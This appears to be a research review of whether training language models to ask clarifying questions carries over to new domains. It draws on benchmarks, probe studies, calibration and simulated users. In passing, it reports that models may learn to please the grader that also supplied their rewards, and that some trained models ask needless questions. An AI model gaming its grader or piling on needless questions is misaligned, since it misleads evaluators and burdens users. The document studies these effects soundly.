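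*When and What to Ask* tests transfer to topics further from the training data. It trains Qwen2.5-7B on maths and medical questions from which a language model has removed important details. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain might become one about "a patient" with chest pain. A checklist records what is missing, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, plays the user and marks the answers. The test adds graduate-level science questions and a mixture of reasoning problems, with details removed in the same way.

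| Topic | Resolves every gap | Right answers, incomplete questions | Right answers, complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (in training) | 34% → 83% | 42% → 73% | 76% → 78% |
| Medicine (in training) | 1% → 56% | 29% → 65% | 65% → 94% |
| Science | 15% → 84% | 9% → 46% | 31% → 50% |
| Mixed reasoning | 30% → 63% | 44% → 61% | 51% → 76% |

The trained model resolved many more gaps on the new topics, and it improved more in science than in either training topic. This is good evidence that it learned more than a list of missing medical and mathematical details.

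The gains in correct answers are harder to interpret, because training also improved performance on complete questions, where there was nothing to ask. In mixed reasoning, the gain was 17 points on incomplete questions and 25 on complete ones, so a general improvement in answering could explain the whole gain on incomplete questions. The evidence from science is more convincing, with gains of 37 points on incomplete questions and 19 on complete ones. Maths gives the clearest sign that asking led to better answers, with gains of 31 points on incomplete questions and only 2 on complete ones, but maths was a training topic, so this result doesn't show that the benefit carries over to new kinds of request.

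Some of the gains on complete questions are surprisingly large. A second version, trained to correct false claims in users' questions, scored 99.2% on the medical questions, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%, and its score on the science questions rose from 30.9% before training to 78.1%. One possible explanation is that the models learned to give answers that Qwen3-30B marks highly, since it both supplied the rewards and marked the test. An independent marker could check this.

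### A different task in the same setting

Trinh and colleagues make the strongest claim that asking is a general skill. Using the reward described earlier, they trained one version of Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks from the database-query half of HiL-Bench and another on 120 tasks from the software-change half. They then tested each version on 30 new tasks from each half.

Each version asked more precise questions, resolved more gaps and passed more tasks in the domain it had trained on. Training in either domain also produced smaller gains in the other. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learns to "detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it", rather than rules specific to databases or code.

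The two domains need different questions. An agent that had only memorised questions about database columns would not have improved at software tasks, so something more general must have carried over.

However, the training could have taught something much simpler than a sense of uncertainty. Both halves use the same agent software and the same tool for questioning the simulated human. The untrained model may have underused that tool, and training in either domain could have taught it to use it more.

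The two domains also share the judge, which rejects broad questions and, when a question covers several gaps, answers only one part. An agent that learns to ask about one detail at a time will therefore resolve more gaps in both domains, even if it notices no more of them than before. Its precision will also rise as it replaces broad questions with specific ones. This habit would be useful with that judge, but a human colleague would usually answer every part of a multi-part question.

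In both domains, an agent also can't fill the gaps by searching the available files or trying a common default, so when it is unsure about one, it should always ask. But in ordinary work, the answer is often in another file, and the agent has to judge whether to keep looking.

Every task has several gaps, so an agent that learned to always expect them would do better in both domains without getting better at recognising when something is missing. Gains were smaller across domains, which also suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to its training domain.

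Trinh and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by giving the trained agent tasks with all the missing information restored, leaving the question tool available, and counting its questions. An agent that detects real uncertainty would ask few questions, while one that always expects gaps would keep asking.

With 30 tasks per domain, one extra success changes the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points, so a small gain could easily be due to chance. The share of gaps resolved is more reliable, because 30 tasks contain over 100 gaps.

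*When and What to Ask* tests transfer between two kinds of flawed question. One model was trained on questions with missing details, and the other on questions in which the user confidently states something false, such as that a particle's chance of surviving doesn't depend on how far it travels. In a strict version of the test, the model may only ask a question or correct the user in its first message, and must answer in its second.

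| Model | Right answers, missing details | Right answers, false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Trained on missing details | 27.1% | 19.8% |
| Trained on false claims | 19.7% | 26.0% |

On the kind of flaw it hadn't trained on, each model gained 70% to 75% as much as the model that had. But under the strict rules, a model also fails if it answers in its first message. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on 387 of the 400 questions with false claims and got only 1% right. Much of the shared gain could come from learning not to answer straight away. Training on missing details encourages this because its reward penalises an early answer more heavily than any other move.

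Training on one kind of request also made models ask more needless questions on the other. In the ordinary version of the test, the model trained on false claims asked at least one question after it had everything it needed in 14% of conversations about missing details, compared with 3% for the specialist and 0.3% for the untrained model. In conversations about false claims, the model trained on missing details did so 21% of the time, up from 0.8% before training.

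### Benchmarks from other researchers

A test that other researchers built is less likely to share the quirks of the training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the training examples from IN3, then tested it on IN3 and two other sets, ClariLM-test and CLAMBER. ClariLM-test has about 2,000 synthetic requests, and the ambiguous ones lack particular information. CLAMBER has about 3,200 questions on many subjects, and half of them are ambiguous.

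The hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F* can be recovered from the accuracy *A*, the F1 score *F*₁ and the ambiguous share *p*:

$$H = \frac{F_1(1-A)}{2p(1-F_1)}, \qquad F = \frac{(1-A)-p(1-H)}{1-p}$$

For the IN3-trained model on CLAMBER, *A* is 0.560, *F*₁ is 0.566 and *p* is 0.5, which gives a hit rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 45%. The next table shows the selectivity gap for this model and for several versions trained on data that Yang and colleagues generated, none of which came from the three test sets.

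| Training | Gap on IN3 | Gap on ClariLM-test | Gap on CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 points | 19 points | 10 points |
| IN3 examples | 62 | 48 | 12 |
| Full CLAIM method | 45 | 63 | 30 |
| CLAIM data labelled by disagreement only | 17 | 47 | −3 |
| CLAIM data labelled by one model's judgement only | −6 | 45 | 3 |

Yang and colleagues say that the IN3-trained model "degrades noticeably" outside IN3, because its accuracy is 90% on IN3, 74% on ClariLM-test and 56% on CLAMBER. But the untrained model also scored lower outside IN3, with 79% on IN3, 61% on ClariLM-test and 55% on CLAMBER. Training therefore added 11 points on IN3, 13 on ClariLM-test and 1 on CLAMBER. The gain carried over fully to ClariLM-test but hardly at all to CLAMBER, where the 1-point difference could be due to chance.

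The model's clarifying questions improved on CLAMBER even though its decisions about when to ask did not. The share of questions that targeted the right missing detail, as judged by a language model, rose from 33% to 56% on CLAMBER, from 25% to 49% on ClariLM-test and from 31% to 71% on IN3. Training on one kind of request may therefore teach a model to write better questions for another kind without teaching it when to ask them.

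The CLAIM method trains the same Llama model on about 10,000 examples that language models labelled without human help. Five different models answer each request, and a program groups their answers by meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group *i*, the disagreement is

$$E = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

This is zero if all five answers mean the same thing, about 0.50 if one model disagrees with the other four, and about 0.67 if they split three to two. The method treats 0.45 or more as a sign that the request needs clarification, so one dissenting model is enough. A separate model judges whether the request itself lacks something important, and another decides the outcome when the two signals conflict, as they did on 52% of the training examples.

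For each request labelled as needing clarification, a model writes three possible questions and simulates a reply to each. The five models then answer again, and CLAIM keeps the question that most reduces their disagreement. A question can reduce disagreement only if it changes some of the answers, which partly addresses the objection that reducing uncertainty about a user's intent may not help with the task.

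The full method widened the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate on all three test sets. On CLAMBER, the hit rate rose from 56% to 74%, while the false-alarm rate fell only slightly, from 47% to 44%. The model still got about a third of the CLAMBER questions wrong, compared with the half it would get wrong by guessing. ClariLM-test is less independent than it seems, because two of the three people behind CLAIM helped create it.

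Training on data labelled by either signal alone lowered the model's accuracy on CLAMBER, from 55% to 49% with disagreement and to 51% with the single model's judgement. These drops are larger than sampling error would normally produce on 3,200 questions. Both versions more than doubled the gap on ClariLM-test, so a developer who tested only there would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop on CLAMBER.

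*When and What to Ask* tested transfer in the opposite direction, by training a model on maths and medicine and testing it on IN3. The model's hit rate rose by 29 points, but its false-alarm rate rose by 38, so its selectivity gap shrank from 65 points to 57. The version trained on false claims asked about every vague task and half of the clear ones, a gap of 50 points. In the stricter two-turn test, the model trained on missing details had a gap of 38 points, compared with 82 for the untrained model.

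These figures fit the warning that rewarding a model for finding gaps can lead it to ask needless questions elsewhere. But the test seems to have been very small, as all the published rates are consistent with 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones. If those were the numbers, the 38% false-alarm rate means the model asked needless questions on three clear tasks, and the increase from zero could be chance. The paper attributes the change to a cautious habit of asking before answering, which developers could adjust to suit the burden on users. It doesn't show that doing so would make the model as selective as it was before.

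Yang and colleagues report the opposite change in false alarms on IN3. Their untrained Llama model asked questions about 11 of 13 clear tasks, and IN3 training reduced this to 4. The untrained Qwen model in *When and What to Ask* asked about none of the clear tasks, yet after training the two models had similar false-alarm rates, 31% for Llama and 38% for Qwen. Because the models and test procedures differed, these results don't show that training on IN3 itself prevents false alarms.

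Training can also damage abilities that the asking tests don't measure. *When and What to Ask* trained the Qwen model by imitation and, separately, by reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the share of incomplete questions in which the model resolved every gap from 21% to 58%, but lowered its score on HealthBench, a set of open-ended conversations about health, from 0.53 to 0.25. Reinforcement learning raised both, to 68% and 0.61. A model that learns to imitate good questions in one format may become less helpful in conversations that need something else.

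The same paper also tested AskToAct, a model another group trained to clarify requests before using software tools. The table compares it with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

| Measure | Untrained Qwen | AskToAct |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete questions, every gap resolved | 21% | 24% |
| Incomplete questions, right answers | 33% | 20% |
| Maths problems from QuestBench, every gap resolved | 38% | 27% |
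| Maths problems from QuestBench, right answers | 32% | 18% |
| IN3, hit rate | 65% | 76% |
| IN3, false-alarm rate | 0% | 13% |

AskToAct asked more often on IN3, but its selectivity gap was almost the same as the untrained model's (64 points compared with 65). On the maths problems, each of which lacks one necessary fact, it obtained the missing fact less often. AskToAct was at a disadvantage because it had to work without the tools it was trained to use, and Qwen2.5-7B may not be the model it started from. Its lower scores for right answers may also reflect weaker maths rather than worse questions. Even so, training to clarify tool-use requests gave it no clear advantage in finding what was missing from a maths problem.

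## Why might a trained asking habit fail to transfer?

A trained model can ask too much or too little on new requests because it keeps a threshold for asking that suited its training, or because fewer of the new requests are ambiguous. Neither makes it worse at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. But the Llama model that Yang and colleagues trained on IN3 became much more selective on IN3 and hardly more selective on CLAMBER, so these two causes can't explain every failure to transfer. The table lists five possible explanations, and several could apply to the same model.

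| Explanation | Where the habit should fail | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no single internal signal of missing information | On kinds of gap absent from training | Training on one kind of gap makes it more selective about another |
| It learned cues from the training format | On requests that someone wrote or edited differently | It stays selective when the format changes |
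| Reinforcement learning left its confidence uninformative | Wherever it has to judge its own uncertainty | Its confidence still separates good guesses from bad ones |
| Reinforcement learning mostly improves the tasks it trains | On tasks that need different reasoning | Gains spread to very different tasks |
| It practised only with cooperative users | With people who can't or won't answer well | It asks less when replies don't help |

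### One signal or several

When a language model reads a request, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Without changing the model, researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether the request lacks information. If one probe worked for every kind of missing information, a model might only have to learn once to ask when the signal the probe detects is strong.

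Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested how far such probes carry over in six open models. They used six sets of questions, each about half unanswerable. Two sets contain maths problems, some lacking necessary information. Two pair each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. The last two include questions nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

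The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Each set | New questions from the same set | 0.94–0.98 (averages per model) |
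| One maths set | The other maths set | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set | The other passage set | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths or passages (SQuAD 2.0) | The other of the two | 0.66–0.94 at one choice of layer, 0.38–0.94 at another |
| Questions nobody can answer (SelfAware) | Maths (SUM) | 0.46–0.57 |

The signal transfers well between question sets that lack information in the same way. Between maths and passages, the result depends on the model and on which layer the probe reads. A score of 0.38 means the probe ranks the questions backwards more often than not.

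Before running the comparison, Kamiński and colleagues decided to call the signals separate if the average AUROC across different sets was 0.65 or less, or at least 0.20 below the average within sets. Four of the six models met this rule, two of them narrowly. All six met it when the researchers chose the layer using only the training set. But the original four met it only because of the size of the drop. They still averaged between 0.72 and 0.76 across sets, well above chance, so some signal carried over, though it was much weaker than within a set.

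The evidence about questions nobody can answer is weaker. A classifier that saw only which words a question contained scored 0.94 on SelfAware, because the dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different language. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, transfer from SelfAware to maths rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They conclude that it's unresolved whether models represent unanswerable questions separately.

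Those questions are the least relevant to clarification, since no user could answer them. The maths problems are the closest match, because a user could provide the missing number. None of the six sets is designed around requests that can be interpreted in several ways, which much clarification training focuses on. The study therefore makes it plausible that a model trained to notice missing numbers would overlook that a request has a second interpretation, but it doesn't test this.

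A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, not that the model uses it. The researchers didn't test whether the model uses it, which would have required altering the signal and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. A probe that fails on new data may have picked up something peculiar to its training set, so its failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a shared signal.

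A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because it measures only ranking. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on some kinds of questions, then used them with a fixed threshold to decide when a model should decline to answer other kinds. For two of the models, the probe flagged 94–99% of the maths questions and none of the SQuAD questions, yet within individual sets it usually ranked questions better than chance. An assistant with the same problem would ask about nearly everything in one domain and never ask in another, even though its signal was usable in both. Adjusting the threshold for each domain might fix much of this without retraining.

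The researchers also built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one detail at a time. On these conversations, probes trained on single questions did no better than chance, and often worse, at the layers where they had worked best. They would have classified the request as complete too early in 74–98% of conversations. This suggests an asking habit learned from single messages could lead a model to stop asking too soon in a dialogue.

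Better detection of missing information might not help much anyway. When a probe trained on other conversations decided when to ask, success rose from 60% to 68% for Granite 4.1 8B but fell from 76% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B. Even when the true labels determined when to ask, Qwen reached only 72%, still below its original 76%. The user would have revealed every detail in later turns, so asking could help less here than in most real requests. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that some models make poor use of replies, so a model could recognise missing information in a new domain, ask about it and do no better.

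### Cues from the training format

Researchers build many training sets by removing information from complete requests, so that they know exactly what is missing. The removal can leave traces that are easier for a model to learn to recognize than the gap.

Suppose every training request lacks exactly one detail. A model that always asks one question and then answers will stop at the right point every time, so training will reward it as much as a model that checks whether anything is still missing. The same habit will make it ask one question too many when a request is complete and two too few when a request lacks three details.

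Using the same editing procedure to create every vague query causes a similar problem. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* starts from 4,930 real queries and weakens or deletes particular types of wording, such as the verb that names the task. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Help me work on this article". The vaguest versions usually keep only 5 to 10 words or word pieces, so a model could learn to ask whenever a request is short or contains a vague verb such as "work on". Intermediate versions make length a less reliable cue because they keep all the details and lose only the purpose. But a language model also rewrites the vague versions for fluency, so they may differ in style from the users' complete queries.

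The trained model in that paper doesn't ask too many questions when queries are complete. This is reassuring, but a model that decided whether to ask based on a query's length and style would pass the same test.

A word-only classifier is an easy way to look for such cues. If it can separate complete requests from incomplete ones, the model may be using the same words. Testing on a second benchmark isn't always enough to rule this out. Kamiński and colleagues' word-only classifiers transferred between the two sets of unanswerable questions with an AUROC of about 0.9, because both sets were assembled with the same flaw. Anyone who saw only that score might have taken it as evidence of a general ability.

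Matched pairs are a stricter control. In one passage set, each question appears once with a passage that supports the answer and once with a similar passage that doesn't. The word-only classifier scored 0.48 on this set, about the same as guessing, while the probes still did well. A clarification test could likewise use the same request twice, leaving out a needed detail the first time and putting it in an attached file or an earlier message the second time, so that the model should ask only the first time.

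Researchers could also vary how many needed details a request leaves out, from none to several, and check whether the number of questions changes to match. To test whether length matters, they could pad a short request with irrelevant text. If the model then asks less often, even though the padding supplies none of the missing details, it has learned to treat shortness as a sign that details are missing.

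A study of a skill other than asking clarifying questions shows how narrow such learning can be. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B to reason about what other people believe. Its accuracy on two-choice questions about what people in a conversation believed rose from 27% to 92%. When it had to list which characters knew something in the same conversations, it scored 41%, compared with 43% before training.

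Sarangi and Salam also trained the model on stories generated from templates, with questions such as what one character thinks another believes. The untrained model did worse as the layers of belief increased, scoring 66% with one layer and 34% with four. After training on one to three layers, it scored 73% with one layer and 94% with four, even though its training hadn't included four. Accuracy shouldn't rise as questions get harder, so they suspect that the model exploited a regularity in the templates, although they didn't identify one. A similar check would work for clarification. If a model detects subtle gaps in requests more reliably than obvious ones, the training data probably contains cues that reveal the gaps.

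### Confidence after reinforcement learning

A model that asks when it is unsure needs a usable measure of its own uncertainty. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right answers and ignores how confident the model was, so it can improve the model's decisions while leaving its confidence a poor guide to whether it is right.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) examined this by training three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions or classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The models learned from 500 examples per task, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the option it chose.

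The table shows the results for the largest model. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. A model that is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time has an error of 15 points. CommonsenseQA supplied training examples. XSTest is a set of safe and unsafe prompts that tests the models trained on a different moderation set.

| Training | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | CommonsenseQA, calibration error | XSTest, accuracy | XSTest, calibration error |
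|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 16.8 | 83.6% | 15.5 |
| Imitation | 81.3% | 6.0 | 86.8% | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 14.8 | 86.2% | 13.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a confidence correction | 82.4% | 10.6 | 88.7% | 6.4 |

Reinforcement learning barely reduced the calibration error. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the model being right more often, since its confidence stayed close to 100%.

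To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question from the untrained models. Between 95% and nearly 100% of the answers had a confidence above 0.99, whether or not they were right. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the answers a model already produces, and here almost none of those were cautious. When the researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another example that reached the opposite conclusion, the model switched its answer in at least 92% of cases, still with confidence close to 1. The final probability seems to reflect how clearly the reasoning supports an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

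Their correction acts directly on that probability. If an answer is wrong, training pushes the options' probabilities closer together. If the answer is right, training keeps the chosen option's probability high.

Adding confidence to the reward may not be enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained this way learns only from confidence values that appear in its own attempts. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a reward that penalised misplaced confidence left the model's average stated confidence at 0.91–0.93 throughout the longest run, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so a better set-up might work.

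The models trained by imitation chose an option immediately, while those trained by reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning itself could account for much of the difference between the two groups, as the swapping experiment suggests. The untrained models were already overconfident, so reinforcement learning mostly failed to fix the problem. But it can also make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

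None of these experiments trained a model to ask. If an assistant asks only when its confidence is below 0.9, and its confidence is nearly always above 0.99, it will almost always guess instead of asking. This could explain why Li and colleagues' model asked so rarely about trivia, but not why the model trained on maths and medicine asked more needless questions on IN3.

Confidence in an answer also differs from confidence about what the user means. A model can be correctly confident that the first Harry Potter book appeared in 1997 but highly uncertain whether the user meant the film. Training that rewards asking affects the decision to ask, which need not depend on the probability of the final answer. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure a clarification model's uncertainty about the user's meaning before and after training, in familiar and new domains.

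### How far reinforcement learning usually carries over

Poor transfer may not be specific to clarifying questions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the versions they started from, on 16 tests of maths, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. None of this training targeted clarifying questions. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other domains.

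Individual models varied widely around these averages. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training domains, but eight got worse inside them too. One model trained on code gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 in both.

In a more controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on maths, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy questions. No copy improved significantly across the domains it hadn't trained on. Maths training did help with code, but training on either maths or code made the model worse at knowledge-heavy questions. A Llama model given the same maths training gained 1.4 points outside maths, so narrow training doesn't always worsen performance in other domains.

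One explanation is that gains carry over when two domains need similar reasoning. This would fit Trinh and colleagues' finding that training on database tasks helped with software tasks and vice versa, since both involve code and precise rules. But similarity is hard to judge in advance, and if researchers call two tasks similar only after seeing the gain, the explanation can fit almost any result.

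Sarangi and Salam found even less transfer. They trained seven versions of a model, one on each combination of three sets of belief questions, and tested them on a fourth set, OpenToM. The trained versions scored between 57% and 62%, while the untrained model, prompted to reason step by step, scored 59%. Accuracy on the training sets kept rising while accuracy on the held-out sets stayed flat, so stopping earlier or training longer would not have helped.

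Both studies compare trained models with untrained ones, so they can't show that a habit learned through reinforcement learning transfers less than one learned through imitation. The results on health conversations in *When and What to Ask* suggest the opposite.

The studies also measure whether a model can solve problems, and asking may transfer differently. Greater willingness to ask can carry over to almost any request, but judging when to ask depends on the details of the task. The model trained on maths and medicine fits this pattern, since it asked about more of both the vague and the clear tasks in IN3. If training generally transfers narrowly, a model could therefore keep the habit of asking on new tasks without the judgement that made it useful.

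### Users who always cooperate

A model that practises only with simulated users who answer every reasonable question never learns that a real user might not answer. It may also learn to trust every reply, even a wrong one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training assumes a cooperative user. They also tested how much the choice of simulated user matters by replacing GPT-4o with two smaller models that had the same information about the user's intent.

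| Simulated user | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Selectivity gap | F1 after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 points | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 22.0% | 63.6 points | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.2% | 13.0% | 33.2 points | 0.536 |

The smallest simulated user often gave wrong answers. In one case the intended meaning was selling and administrative expenses, but when the assistant asked which expense it meant, it answered research and development. Li and colleagues checked eight ambiguous cases by hand and found that the smallest user's reply matched the intended meaning in only one, while the 7-billion-parameter user was right in all eight.

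With the unreliable user, the assistant asked clarifying questions on about half as many ambiguous requests. It decides whether to ask a first question before it sees any reply, so the lower hit rate must come from training, though each result is from a single run. Asking less makes sense if replies are usually wrong, but the assistant also became worse at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. Its sensitivity (*d′*) fell from 1.78 to 1.03. Making simulated users less reliable could therefore make a model more cautious about asking but worse at judging when to ask, unless it can tell from the conversation which users are worth asking.

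The same rule for when to ask questions can help with one user and hurt with another. In Kamiński and colleagues' conversations, using the probe to decide when Granite should ask lowered success from 59% to 49% when the user ignored the questions and continued with a script. It raised success from 60% to 68% when the user answered them.

This explanation applies mainly to new users, though. It can't explain why a model becomes less selective on new requests when the simulated user answering its questions is just as cooperative.

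### What the successful transfers rule out

Trinh and colleagues' results make it unlikely that a model needs a separate signal of missing information for every domain. But their database and software tasks contain the same three types of gap, so a model with a different signal for each type could still improve in both domains.

Format cues could account for part of the gains on HiL-Bench and on the banking and telecoms conversations, because the researchers built the training and test sets the same way. They are less likely to explain the results of Yang and colleagues' full method, which made a model more selective on three test sets that supplied none of its training data.

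*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* also reports that, without further training, its model did better on AmbigQA and on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. The paper's editing procedure didn't produce either dataset, so the model must have learned something that works outside that procedure's format. But it could have learned only to ask more readily, which would help on AmbigQA because most of its questions are ambiguous.

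The successes also show that transfer is usually but not always narrow, since reinforcement learning on maths and medicine led to better questions about science. They provide less evidence about confidence, because a model can learn to ask more precise questions without judging its uncertainty any better.

Most of these tests used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so they barely test the explanation about cooperative users. M R and colleagues' model did help real people, but in a task where they could easily answer its questions.
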